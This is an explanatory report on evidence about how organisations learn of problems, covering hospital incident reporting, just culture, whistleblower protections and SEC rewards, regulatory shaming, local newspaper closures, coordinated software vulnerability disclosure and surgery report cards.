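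Companies with more reports did not have more legal trouble, which suggests that the number of reports depended more on people's willingness to report than on the amount of misconduct, as in Edmondson's hospital units. Managers may also have used the reports to fix problems before anyone sued.

The study does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because employees are more likely to use a hotline at a well-run company, which would probably have fewer lawsuits anyway. Stubben and Welch controlled for many measurable differences between companies, but no control can fully capture whether managers are honest. A better test would introduce a new hotline at randomly chosen offices first and at the others later. Meanwhile, a board should ask questions if a hotline receives no reports, particularly in a company with thousands of employees.

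### Hospital incident reports

Most hospitals have had incident forms for decades but still miss many incidents. In 1995, David Cullen and colleagues compared incident reports at a Boston hospital with a more thorough search for injuries caused by drugs. Staff had filed reports for only 3 of the 54 injuries. Three decades later, the inspector general's study of Medicare patients found that hospitals' systems had missed about half of the harm.

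Fear only partly explains why people don't report problems. Anita Tucker and Edmondson studied how 26 nurses at nine hospitals handled everyday problems, most of which the nurses had not caused, such as missing supplies or medicines. Mentioning a missing box of gloves is less embarrassing than admitting a mistake, yet in 93% of cases the nurses just worked around the problem, perhaps by taking supplies from the next ward, which left that ward short. The other 7% is a generous count, since it includes any case in which a nurse told somebody who might be able to help.

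The nurses were experienced and worked at hospitals with good reputations. They encountered about one failure an hour and had little time to spare, and psychological safety would not give them more time. They also worked in a profession where people are admired for coping by themselves.

Many staff also stop reporting because they never hear what came of their reports. In a survey of Australian hospitals by Sue Evans and colleagues (2006), the most common barrier was a lack of feedback, which 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses mentioned.

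Monazam Tabrizi and Masri (2021), in *Towards safer healthcare*, found that the main obstacles came after people had reported problems. They interviewed 40 clinicians at two English hospitals, one among the ten best performers in the National Health Service and the other among the twenty worst. Clinicians at both were willing to report. The better hospital had more trust and made more use of small failures, but neither reliably turned lessons into new practice, because local managers did not get involved. The study lacks the managers' own accounts, and clinicians who agree to discuss their mistakes with a researcher may be unusually willing to report them.

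A hospital could therefore double its incident reports and end up with a longer queue of reports but no improvement in safety. MedPath's *Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a trial that compares a redesigned reporting system with the existing one across 20 nursing units at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The trial tests whether nurses report more of the most important medication incidents, and separately whether those incidents become less common.

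### Just culture

People report few of their errors if their employer punishes every one, but an employer that never punished anyone could not dismiss a surgeon for operating drunk. "Just culture" is an attempt to avoid both problems. Some writers, including Monazam Tabrizi and Masri, use the term for a culture without blame, but in aviation it usually means that people are punished for recklessness but not for honest mistakes.

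David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring the idea into American health care in 2001, sorts conduct by the choice a person made, not by how much harm it caused. Three technicians at the kettle company might all send out a kettle with a loose handle:

| What the technician did | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Picked up the wrong screw from two similar boxes | Human error | Support the technician and separate the boxes |
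| Skipped the final check, as everyone does when busy | At-risk behaviour | Coach the technician and find out why people skip it |
| Saw that the handle was cracked and sent it anyway | Reckless behaviour | Discipline |

The psychologist James Reason also recommended asking whether another person with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, dismissing the technician will not help much, because the replacement will be working with the same two boxes.

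Critics object that immunity weakens accountability. A patient's family may reasonably feel that a hospital is protecting its own staff. Someone who expects a pardon may also take less care, or file a report only because a colleague saw the mistake. These objections are stronger when the person made a deliberate choice. The threat of punishment can discourage a pilot from flying below a safe altitude to save time, but it can't do much to stop a pilot from mishearing a number. This difference is a good reason for the exceptions in the ASRS waiver. A hospital can also hold staff accountable for reporting promptly and managers for responding, without punishing the original slip.

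Just culture also has critics who think it still punishes too readily. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that who gets to draw the line between an honest mistake and recklessness matters more than the line itself. It is hard to judge a choice without regard to its outcome, and a manager who knows that a patient died may see recklessness in a shortcut that the whole ward took every day. The manager may also have caused the shortcut by cutting staff.

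An employer also cannot promise that the courts will respect its policy. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative and reported the mistake at once. The patient died. The hospital dismissed Vaught, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Prosecutors said she had ignored several warnings. The American Nurses Association warned that the case would discourage other nurses from admitting their mistakes.

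### What a reporting system needs

Protection from people who could punish the reporter is the best-supported way to encourage reporting. An organisation can send reports to a separate office with no say over pay or discipline, and set out in advance which conduct it will excuse. The Danish figures and the FAA's decision to bring in NASA both support this, although neither was a controlled experiment. Confidential reports are usually more useful than anonymous ones because the investigator can ask questions, but people who do not trust the office need an anonymous option too. Removing names also gives little protection in a team of six, because everybody knows who was on duty.

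Reporting should take a few minutes and not require proof or a solution. People who report a problem should hear what the organisation decided, even if it decided to do nothing. The evidence for giving this feedback comes mostly from surveys that ask staff what would make them report, which is weaker evidence than an observed change in their behaviour.

Somebody with a budget and the authority to make changes has to answer each serious report by a fixed date. Otherwise, the other features will only produce more reports that managers ignore. Managers should also avoid setting targets for the number of reports, because staff can meet a low target by keeping quiet and a high one by reporting trivial problems. Periodic checks of charts, returned kettles or flight data give a better idea of how many problems go unreported.

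## What happens when an employee takes a concern outside?

An employee who reports a problem and gets no answer can drop it, resign or tell someone else, usually another manager. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, followed these attempts through the records of Public Concern at Work, an independent British advice line for people worried about wrongdoing at work. In 2009 and 2010, 868 callers had raised a concern at least once. Of these, 484 had raised it a second time, 142 a third and 22 a fourth, which was as far as the researchers counted.

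Callers generally raised a concern two or three times inside the organisation before going outside, if they did so at all. They tended to choose a more independent listener each time, moving from a line manager to a senior manager or the audit department, and then perhaps to a regulator. In 72% of cases the alleged wrongdoer outranked the caller, so the line manager might well have been that person or have worked for them.

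The numbers may have fallen partly because some callers gave up or carried on without ringing the advice line again, so the fall does not show that managers solved most of the problems. The sample also leaves out people whose manager fixed the problem at once, because they had no reason to call. Surveys of Australian public servants, which Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite, give a better idea of ordinary reporting. In those surveys, 97% of reports started inside the organisation and 90% stayed there.

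Many whistleblowers don't set out to become whistleblowers. The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe interviewed more than 200 of them in the United States in the 1990s, and many had told a manager about a problem and expected the manager to deal with it. They became determined opponents when management tried to discredit or punish them. An employer that retaliates to keep a problem quiet may therefore prompt the employee to disclose it.

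The evidence is mixed on whether going outside gets the problem fixed. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe a study of 33 legal cases in which employees lost their jobs for whistleblowing. Those who had gone outside were more likely to trigger an investigation or a remedy, while those who stayed inside had often complained to managers who were involved in the wrongdoing. But three field studies of American federal employees and North American auditors found no significant difference between the two routes. These comparisons are difficult because the easy problems get solved inside the organisation, leaving the hard ones for outside recipients.

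### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at what drives people through this process and how it affects them. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 details of each case. Where the sources were unclear, the paper gives a range. For example, 17 of the 30 people clearly suffered retaliation and another 3 may have, so the retaliation rate is given as 57–67%.

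| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Made their first report to someone outside | 50% |
| Made their last report to someone outside | At least 83% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
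| Gained in their career | 17–30% |

Half of these whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, a far larger share than in the Australian surveys. The most likely reason is that the list covers notable whistleblowers, and an employee whose manager fixes the problem after one conversation does not become well known.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, biased towards famous cases, and limited to people who succeeded. It therefore can't show how whistleblowers differ from colleagues who kept quiet, or how often a warning fails. The bias could push the retaliation figure in either direction. Being sacked makes a better news story, which would raise the figure, but employers may also have silenced some people so effectively that nobody heard of them, which would lower it.

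The figure for moral motives also needs some caution, since whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case. The motives also overlap, and at least a third of these people had a grudge and still succeeded as whistleblowers. An employer that dismisses a report because its author is bitter about a missed promotion may be dismissing an accurate report.

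### Who uncovers fraud?

Employees have an advantage in detecting fraud because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) measured how often employees expose it. They read about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to work out who had first brought it to light. The company itself exposed about 30% of the cases, often after a change of management or a financial crisis.

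Employees exposed 17% of the remaining 152 alleged frauds, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, only 7%. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, who had taken her concerns to the chief executive. The frauds are described as alleged because the researchers found them through shareholder lawsuits, which companies almost always settle without admitting anything.

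*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, gives more recent figures from 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and internal audit uncovered 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they helped to uncover roughly a quarter of the frauds.

Employees may have a larger share here because 90% of the cases involved someone stealing or misusing the employer's own assets, which the employer wanted to know about. In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, the company had allegedly deceived its investors, so an employee who reported the fraud was often accusing the people in charge. Both sets of figures leave out undiscovered frauds, so neither shows what share of employees who know about a fraud say anything.

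In the earlier study, 10 of the 27 employees who exposed a fraud concealed their identity. Of the other 17, 14 said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Many also reported moving to another industry, and often to another town. Rank seems to offer some protection. According to a Board Agenda article on the British advice-line research, executives received more support, while unskilled workers suffered the most retaliation short of dismissal.

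### How reward programmes work

The United States pays some whistleblowers for taking this risk. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. The SEC has run a separate programme for violations of securities law since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. It works like this:

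1. Someone voluntarily sends the SEC original information about a possible violation.
2. The SEC investigates. If it wins sanctions of more than $1 million, the person can apply for an award.
3. The SEC decides whether the information contributed to its success. If it did, the award is between 10 and 30% of the money that the SEC collects.
4. The money comes from a fund that violators' penalties pay for, so investors who lost money do not pay for the award.

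A whistleblower normally gets the full 30% of what the company pays if that comes to about $5 million or less. For example, if the company pays $10 million, the whistleblower would normally get $3 million. In larger cases, the SEC may pay a higher percentage to someone who gave a lot of help or used the company's internal reporting system, and a lower percentage to someone who delayed reporting or took part in the misconduct.

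A whistleblower's award must be smaller than the penalty the employer pays. If a $1 million fine produced a $1.5 million award, an employer and an employee could stage an offence together and split the extra $500,000.

The SEC's whistleblower awards fell from more than $255 million for 47 people in fiscal 2024 (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024) to just over $60 million for 48 people in fiscal 2025 (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. In August 2026, Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* reported that total payments were slightly higher than in 2025 but that the average award was the smallest ever. One very large award can dominate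 a year's total, so these changes do not necessarily mean that the tips have become worse.

An employee who takes a concern outside risks future earnings for an award that may never come. The average award in fiscal 2025 was about $1.25 million, so someone who expects to lose $500,000 in future earnings would need a 40% chance of receiving that much to break even, before accounting for taxes and years of waiting. One whistleblower in 2025 saved the SEC's staff a great deal of time but received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money from the offender. *The Costs and Labour of Whistleblowing* points out that research contains little detail on what speaking out costs people financially, so it is also hard to say how large an award should be.

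The best evidence that rewards bring in more reports comes from health care, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for regulation and the typical number of management layers in an industry. But the percentages imply only about 22 health-care cases, with 9 exposed by employees, and health care may differ from other industries in unmeasured ways. For example, a nurse may find it harder to ignore fraud that affects patients than an accountant would to ignore fraud that affects shareholders.

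### Objections to rewards

Rewards may attract false tips as well as true ones. Sending a tip takes almost no effort, and two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 that the SEC received in fiscal 2025. But the SEC pays only for tips that help it win a case, which should discourage people from sending false ones mainly for money.

Dyck and colleagues tested this objection by counting weak shareholder lawsuits, which they defined as those dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. These made up a smaller share of lawsuits in health care than in other industries, although health-care employees had more to gain from making accusations. The test is indirect because shareholders and their lawyers bring these suits, not employees.

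Beri and Baker argue, correctly, that false tips do little harm to law-abiding companies as long as regulators can recognise them, but somebody still has to read them. Critics of the SEC programme say that 30 to 50 people sift its tips, which would mean between 540 and 900 tips each in a year like 2025. A true warning could wait a long time to be read. False tips are therefore a better reason to pay for more staff than to abolish rewards.

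Companies also worry that employees who could earn millions from a regulator will go there first, so that managers never get the chance to fix a problem early. The British callers mostly raised their concerns internally first, but few of them could have expected a reward, so their behaviour doesn't show what employees do when one is available. For a more relevant study, published in 2010, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act. Most of the insiders among them had first complained internally, though people who were hoping for money from the start might not admit it to a researcher.

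American law encourages some employees to skip the internal channel. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects many employees who tell a supervisor about securities fraud, but its remedies are less generous. So a cautious employee has a reason to contact the SEC immediately, even without the prospect of an award. If companies want to hear about problems first, changing this rule might help them more than opposing awards.

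The hardest objection to test is that rewards weaken the moral motive to report. Someone who would have reported a fraud because it was wrong may hesitate if colleagues will think they did it for the money. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that experiments on this point conflict but that rewards made people more likely to report overall. The whistleblowers in Kesselheim's study named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they stood to receive a share of the money. But the study covered only people who came forward, so it left out anyone whom the reward put off.

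A reward helps detect fraud if it attracts more reports than it deters. Suppose 20 of 100 employees who know about a fraud would report it from conscience. If a reward puts off 5 of them and attracts 15 others, reports rise from 20 to 30. The health-care figures suggest that large rewards produce a net gain. People who object to being paid can decline to apply for the reward, though their colleagues may not believe that they declined.

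### When the danger is legal

The standard definition of whistleblowing among researchers, which Janet Near and Marcia Miceli proposed in 1985, covers illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices. Many laws are narrower. The SEC's programme, for example, covers only violations of securities law. An employee who reveals something dangerous that no law forbids may get no reward or protection, and may also be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

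This gap matters most for new technologies, because governments tend to write safety rules after a danger has become widely known. Suppose a chemist at the kettle company finds that steam from a new plastic damages the lungs of rats. She may be the first person to know about the danger, so there is no specific law yet for the company to have broken. If she waits until there is one, her warning will be much less useful.

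Some laws protect workers who report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act covers workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is at risk. American law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In 1986 that protection would not have covered Roger Boisjoly, who warned about Challenger's O-rings, because he worked for a contractor. Congress later passed similar protection for contractors' staff, but no general federal law covers private employees who report a danger to the public.

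Whistleblowers sometimes get round the gap by reporting a danger as a financial offence. Frances Haugen, who left Facebook in 2021 with internal research on the harm its products could do, filed complaints with the SEC arguing that the company had misled investors. Such a complaint works only if the company has investors and has told them something false. A company that says nothing about a danger, or describes it accurately in a document few people read, may be safe.

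Legislators have reasons to be cautious about protecting every report of danger. A court can usually decide whether a company broke a rule, but whether a product is too dangerous is partly a matter of judgement. Employees could also use a broad law to publish trade secrets over an ordinary disagreement. British law deals with this by setting stricter conditions for telling the public than for telling an employer or a regulator. A similar rule could let the chemist take her rat study to a regulator without giving her the right to post the plastic's formula online.

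An employee may also be unsure whether her concern is serious enough to count. Beri and Baker raise this problem for AI, where employees may struggle to judge whether a system is high-risk before anyone has used it. They recommend an office to advise people before they report.

### Protection, anonymity and rewards

| Remedy | How it helps | Main weakness | Does it work for lawful danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
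| Legal protection | The employee can sue to get back their job or lost pay | It usually comes after the punishment, and cannot stop other employers from avoiding the person | Only if the law mentions danger |
| Anonymity | The employer does not know whom to punish | The employer may guess, and investigators may be unable to ask questions | Yes, while the secret lasts |
| Rewards | Money can make up for a damaged career | Payment is late and uncertain | Not if it depends on a fine |

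Legal protection is popular with legislators, but there is limited evidence that it encourages employees to report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees' share of fraud detections fell from 18% to 13% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened their protection. They suggest that keeping a job does little to make up for being shunned at work, and is no benefit if the company goes bankrupt.

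This comparison is weaker than it looks because auditors' share of exposed cases rose from 6% to 24% in the same period. Even if everyone else had exposed as many cases as before, the auditors' extra cases would have lowered employees' share to about 15%. The figures are compatible with protection having had little effect, but they do not show that it discouraged anyone from reporting. They also cover only a short period after the law.

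Anonymity prevents retaliation rather than compensating for it. Only 4 of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers sought it, and 2 of those, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified. Beri and Baker suspect that the number is low because they chose famous cases and because many of the whistleblowers were under stress. The fraud study included 10 employees whose identities were concealed, which suggests that anonymity is more popular than Beri and Baker's sample indicates. As with internal reports, it gives little protection when only a few people had the information.

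Rewards have the strongest evidence in their favour, mainly for frauds that lead to large penalties. They can't easily be extended to dangers that break no law, because a reward set at 30% of the fine is worth nothing when there is no fine. A government could pay a fixed sum for a valuable safety warning, but someone would have to judge its value, perhaps before any harm had occurred. For an employee who knows of a danger the law doesn't yet cover, it would probably help more to extend legal protection to people who report such dangers and to provide a confidential way to reach a regulator.

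None of these remedies gives people a reason to think that the regulator will act. Beri and Baker found that doubt that the regulator would act had discouraged the whistleblower in 12 of the 17 cases where they could tell, and fear of retaliation had done so in 13 of 18. A regulator that has no power over a lawful danger can keep the chemist's name secret but can't do anything about the plastic.

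## Does public criticism make organisations change?

If the regulator has no power over the kettle company's new plastic, the chemist who found the danger could take her evidence to a newspaper. Once the story is published, the chief executive may learn something that lower-level managers had left out of their reports, and customers may stop buying the kettles. A regulator or legislator may decide to act after all, and rival manufacturers may check their own plastics before a journalist does.

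A critic needs to judge whether managers are likely to know about the problem already. If they don't, a private letter will work as well as a published article and do less damage. If they know and have decided to wait, a letter will probably achieve nothing.

### Naming workplaces that break safety rules

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, standardised a policy that one of its directors called "regulation by shaming". OSHA would send a press release to local newspapers and the trade press whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It told its regional offices about the cutoff but did not tell the public. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a factory fined $39,000 was therefore much like one fined $41,000, except that the second was far more likely to appear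 in the local paper.

Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used the cutoff to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within 5 km, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

Johnson scaled up the 73% estimate from a smaller difference, as his 2017 draft shows. OSHA's offices did not apply the cutoff consistently, so a fine above it raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. Neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff averaged 0.45 fewer violations than neighbours of those just below, who averaged 2.36. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per press release, or 73% of 2.36. This estimate is valid if nothing else changed at the cutoff, and Johnson found no effect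 when he repeated the analysis with arbitrary cutoffs.

Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release. The draft had put the number at 40 or more, counting only neighbours within 5 km, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact multiple. The draft's estimated reduction in serious accidents also looks too large. Accidents that killed someone or put at least three workers in hospital were 47% less common near workplaces above the cutoff. If the extra press releases caused that entire difference, each one would have prevented more serious accidents than a typical group of neighbours had to begin with. Such accidents are rare, and chance probably inflated the estimate.

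Neighbours might have improved because they feared an inspection or because they feared the publicity. In the draft, violations that the press release had not mentioned fell at least as much as those it had. If neighbours had only learned that OSHA was cracking down on, say, missing guardrails, they would mainly have fixed their guardrails. The improvement also occurred only where unions were strong, which suggests that employers worried about what their workers would do with the news. This is weaker evidence than the cutoff itself, because areas with strong unions differ in other ways too. Customers can also react. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

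The press releases had no detectable effect on workplaces in other sectors, even nearby ones. Managers apparently make changes only if they think the same thing could have happened to them.

### When local newspapers close

Publicity from press releases depends on newspapers printing them, and Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied how companies behaved after a local paper closed. They used data on 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 American facilities between 2000 and 2017, comparing facilities near a closed newspaper with facilities elsewhere. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

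A town that loses its newspaper may be in decline, and struggling businesses may break more rules for that reason. Heese and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they found that the increase in misconduct was concentrated in facilities of large or well-known companies, which newspapers cover most, and in counties that had only one paper. A general decline should have affected other facilities in the same counties too. Second, they looked at closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers, and again found more misconduct.

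These figures cover only violations that an agency detected and punished. If agencies rely partly on newspapers for leads, they would have missed more violations after a closure, and the real increase would be larger. The loss of a local newspaper may matter less if others take over its scrutiny, and journalists in *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* say that national papers, financial analysts and rating agencies can partly do so.

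Newspapers do not always scrutinise companies closely. Heese and colleagues cite research by Umit Gurun and Alexander Butler, who found that local papers wrote more favourably about local companies and linked this to advertising. Heese and colleagues also describe conflicting studies on whether press coverage in general changes what companies do. In one, critical coverage in British and American newspapers led Russian companies to treat shareholders better, partly by putting pressure on Russian regulators. In another, press coverage of high executive pay in the United States did not lead companies to change it. The results may differ because high pay is legal and changing it would mean overruling a company's own senior managers.

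### Newspapers and relief in India

Governments also respond to public attention. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess studied how 16 Indian states reacted to poor harvests and floods between 1958 and 1992. In their theory, some politicians help people in need only if voters will hear about it, so relief should depend on how many people read newspapers.

When food production fell by 10%, public food distribution rose by 1% in a state with median newspaper circulation and by 2.28% in a state at the 75th percentile. States with more newspaper readers also spent more on relief for the same flood damage, and both responses were stronger where more people voted.

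Papers in regional languages accounted for the link between newspaper circulation and relief, while papers in English and Hindi made no clear difference. This suggests that circulation was not simply a sign of a richer or better-educated state, since it is hard to think of a general advantage that would raise readership of only the regional papers. Regional papers were more likely to cover a local crop failure, and the people who needed the food could read them. However, Besley and Burgess measured the amount of relief and did not test whether it reached the hungriest people or saved lives.

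Besley and Burgess mention the argument, popularised by the economist Amartya Sen, that a free press and elections help to explain why India has had no major famine since independence. In China in 1959, officials who knew about the bad harvest did not have to fear a free press or voters.

### Software vulnerability disclosure

Software companies have the most developed system for using outside critics. Independent researchers constantly look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in software, often without an invitation. Publishing a flaw puts pressure on the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) to fix it, but may also teach criminals how to exploit it. Over about three decades, researchers and vendors have worked out rules for handling this conflict.

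Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has one of the best-known sets of rules. Google Project Zero (2019) describes the process, which it last updated in July 2025:

1. A researcher sends the vendor a private report with the technical details, and a 90-day clock starts.
2. Within about a week, Project Zero announces that it has reported something. The notice names the vendor, the product and the deadline but does not describe the flaw.
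3. If the vendor releases a patch in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install it.
4. If there is no patch after 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details anyway. It may wait up to 14 more days for a patch that is nearly ready.
5. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the refusal.

If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90. Many vendors also run bug bounties, which pay researchers for valid reports.

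Disclosure with a deadline, unlike a newspaper story, begins with a private warning, so a vendor that only lacked the information can fix the problem quietly. The threat of publication puts pressure on vendors that would otherwise do nothing. A vendor that disagrees can refuse, but other experts can then examine its reasons. According to Schoen (2022), vendors refused to fix 14 of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021 under its standard deadline.

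In 2010, Ashish Arora and colleagues measured how making a software flaw public affects how soon the vendor patches it. They used records from CERT, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and from a public database. Once a flaw became public, the vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose to almost two and a half times its previous level. For example, a vendor with a 4% chance of releasing a patch each week has an even chance of doing so within about 17 weeks. With a 10% weekly chance, that falls to less than 7 weeks.

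Project Zero's figures suggest that deadlines work too. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 reported flaws under the deadline. Since the 14-day extension began in 2015, they had fixed 85% within 90 days and another 12% during the extension, so many of them seem to have been working to the deadline. Before setting deadlines, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the timing for more than a decade. Many fixes then took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

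This comparison has no control group, and software companies became better at handling security reports over the same years for other reasons. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritise its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from delaying fixes for other flaws, some of which could have been more dangerous.

Google supports deadlines for fixing reported flaws but sometimes misses them. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's public list of reports, *Reporting Transparency*, showed 57 resolved reports from that year, 54 of them fixed within 90 days. Another six were past their deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own products. Google had resolved only one of six reports on its Pixel phones within 90 days, and two others had been open for 231 days. Outsiders can see these delays because Project Zero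 lists Google's missed deadlines alongside those of other companies.

A patch also does not protect users until it reaches their devices. Willis (2025) explained, when announcing the early notices, that a component's maker may fix it long before the companies that use the component pass the fix on. The notices tell those companies to expect a fix. Delivery to users' devices is the last step in the correction sequence, and it is still hard to observe. The 2026 list gives the date when a patch first reached a user's device for only 11 of the 57 resolved reports.

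### Immediate or coordinated disclosure?

Some researchers prefer to publish a security flaw as soon as they find it. They argue that criminals may already know about it, and that users who learn of the danger can switch the product off or protect themselves another way. Vendors have a long record of ignoring private reports, and immediate publication removes that option.

Supporters of coordinated disclosure reply that publishing a flaw before a patch exists gives attackers instructions while most users can do nothing to protect themselves. In the original form of coordinated disclosure, the vendor decides when to publish. Project Zero's deadline is a compromise that takes this decision away from the vendor but still allows time for a fix.

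The main question is how much publication helps attackers. Project Zero claims that its occasional publication of an unfixed flaw makes little difference in the short term, because it usually reveals only one part of an attack, and anyone able to build the rest could probably have found another way in. The security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute, however, followed 473 flaws that attackers had used in 2019. According to SC Magazine, attackers had a 47-day head start when someone published working attack code before a patch was available. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* adds that early publication of such code did not make companies fix the problem more urgently.

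The research covers only flaws that attackers used, so it can't show how often early publication is harmless. It also concerns attack code, whereas Arora and colleagues studied publication of the flaw itself. Both results could be right, in which case a critic should publish enough for others to check the claim but hold back attack code until users have had time to install the patch. That works for software because a good description of a flaw can convince an expert without harming anyone. The case for withholding details is weaker when people need them to protect themselves, for example from a poisonous plastic.

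### Surgery report cards

Publicity can also lead people to improve the published figure without improving the work. From about 1990, New York and then Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. Researchers at New York's health department reported that the state's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992.

A surgeon can lower their published death rate by operating better or by refusing the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon has 90 patients with a 1% risk of dying in the operation and 10 with a 15% risk. On average, 2.4 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon refuses the ten sickest, the published rate falls from 2.4% to 1%. But if those ten have a 25% risk of dying without the operation, on average one more person will die than if the surgeon had operated on them. Adjusting the rate for illness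 reduces the incentive to refuse very sick patients but does not remove it, because a surgeon can notice signs of danger that are not in the data.

In 2003, David Dranove and colleagues tested for this by comparing elderly heart-attack patients in the two states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. They included people who never had an operation, whose deaths do not appear in a surgeon's figures. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients. One benefit of the report cards was that very ill patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to them, but costs rose overall and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

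Doctors' own accounts support this. When Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

Report cards and OSHA's press releases both damaged reputations but had very different results. One possible reason is that surgeons could choose which patients entered the figures, while employers could not choose what the OSHA inspector would look at. The simplest way for an employer to avoid a bad inspection was to follow the rules.

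### How organisations react to attack

In 1981 the management researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that people, groups and organisations tend to become more rigid under threat. They take in less information and fall back on what they already know how to do, and control moves towards the top. This threat-rigidity theory implies that an organisation may be least able to consider whether its critics are right when it is under public attack.

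If a newspaper attacked the kettle company over its plastic, for example, the company might tell employees to refer all questions to its lawyers. The chemist would then find it harder to discuss the rat study with her colleagues. Managers would probably also repeat a familiar defence, such as that the plastic had already passed a laboratory test.

Staw and colleagues thought rigidity could help in a familiar danger, such as a factory fire, when a well-practised response can be the right one. Rigidity does most harm when the problem is new, which is also when an organisation would need double-loop learning.

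The theory came from a review of earlier research, much of it about individuals and small groups under stress, rather than from a test of public criticism. Some evidence on accidents suggests the opposite, since the railroads Baum and Dahlin studied seemed to search more widely when their accident rates were off target. But a disappointing accident rate may feel less threatening than a hostile headline, and it lets managers look for causes without first having to defend themselves in public.

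### When the critics are wrong

Organisations respond to pressure whether or not their critics have the facts right. In 1995 the oil company Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil-storage platform, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it, motorists in several countries boycotted Shell's petrol stations, and the company gave up the plan. Greenpeace had claimed that more than 5,000 tonnes of oil remained on board. It apologised for the estimate that September, and independent inspectors later put the amount at roughly 100 tonnes. Anyone who had supported the boycott mainly because of the oil had therefore relied on a figure about fifty times too high. Greenpeace still objected to dumping at sea in principle, and European governments largely banned it for such platforms in 1998.

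Critics also tend to pursue what is easy to show. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined American television coverage of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They estimated that a food shortage had to kill almost 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. The United States was also less likely to send relief when a disaster happened during the Olympic Games, which left less room in the news. As in India, publicity made the government more responsive, but it did so for the disasters that made good television.

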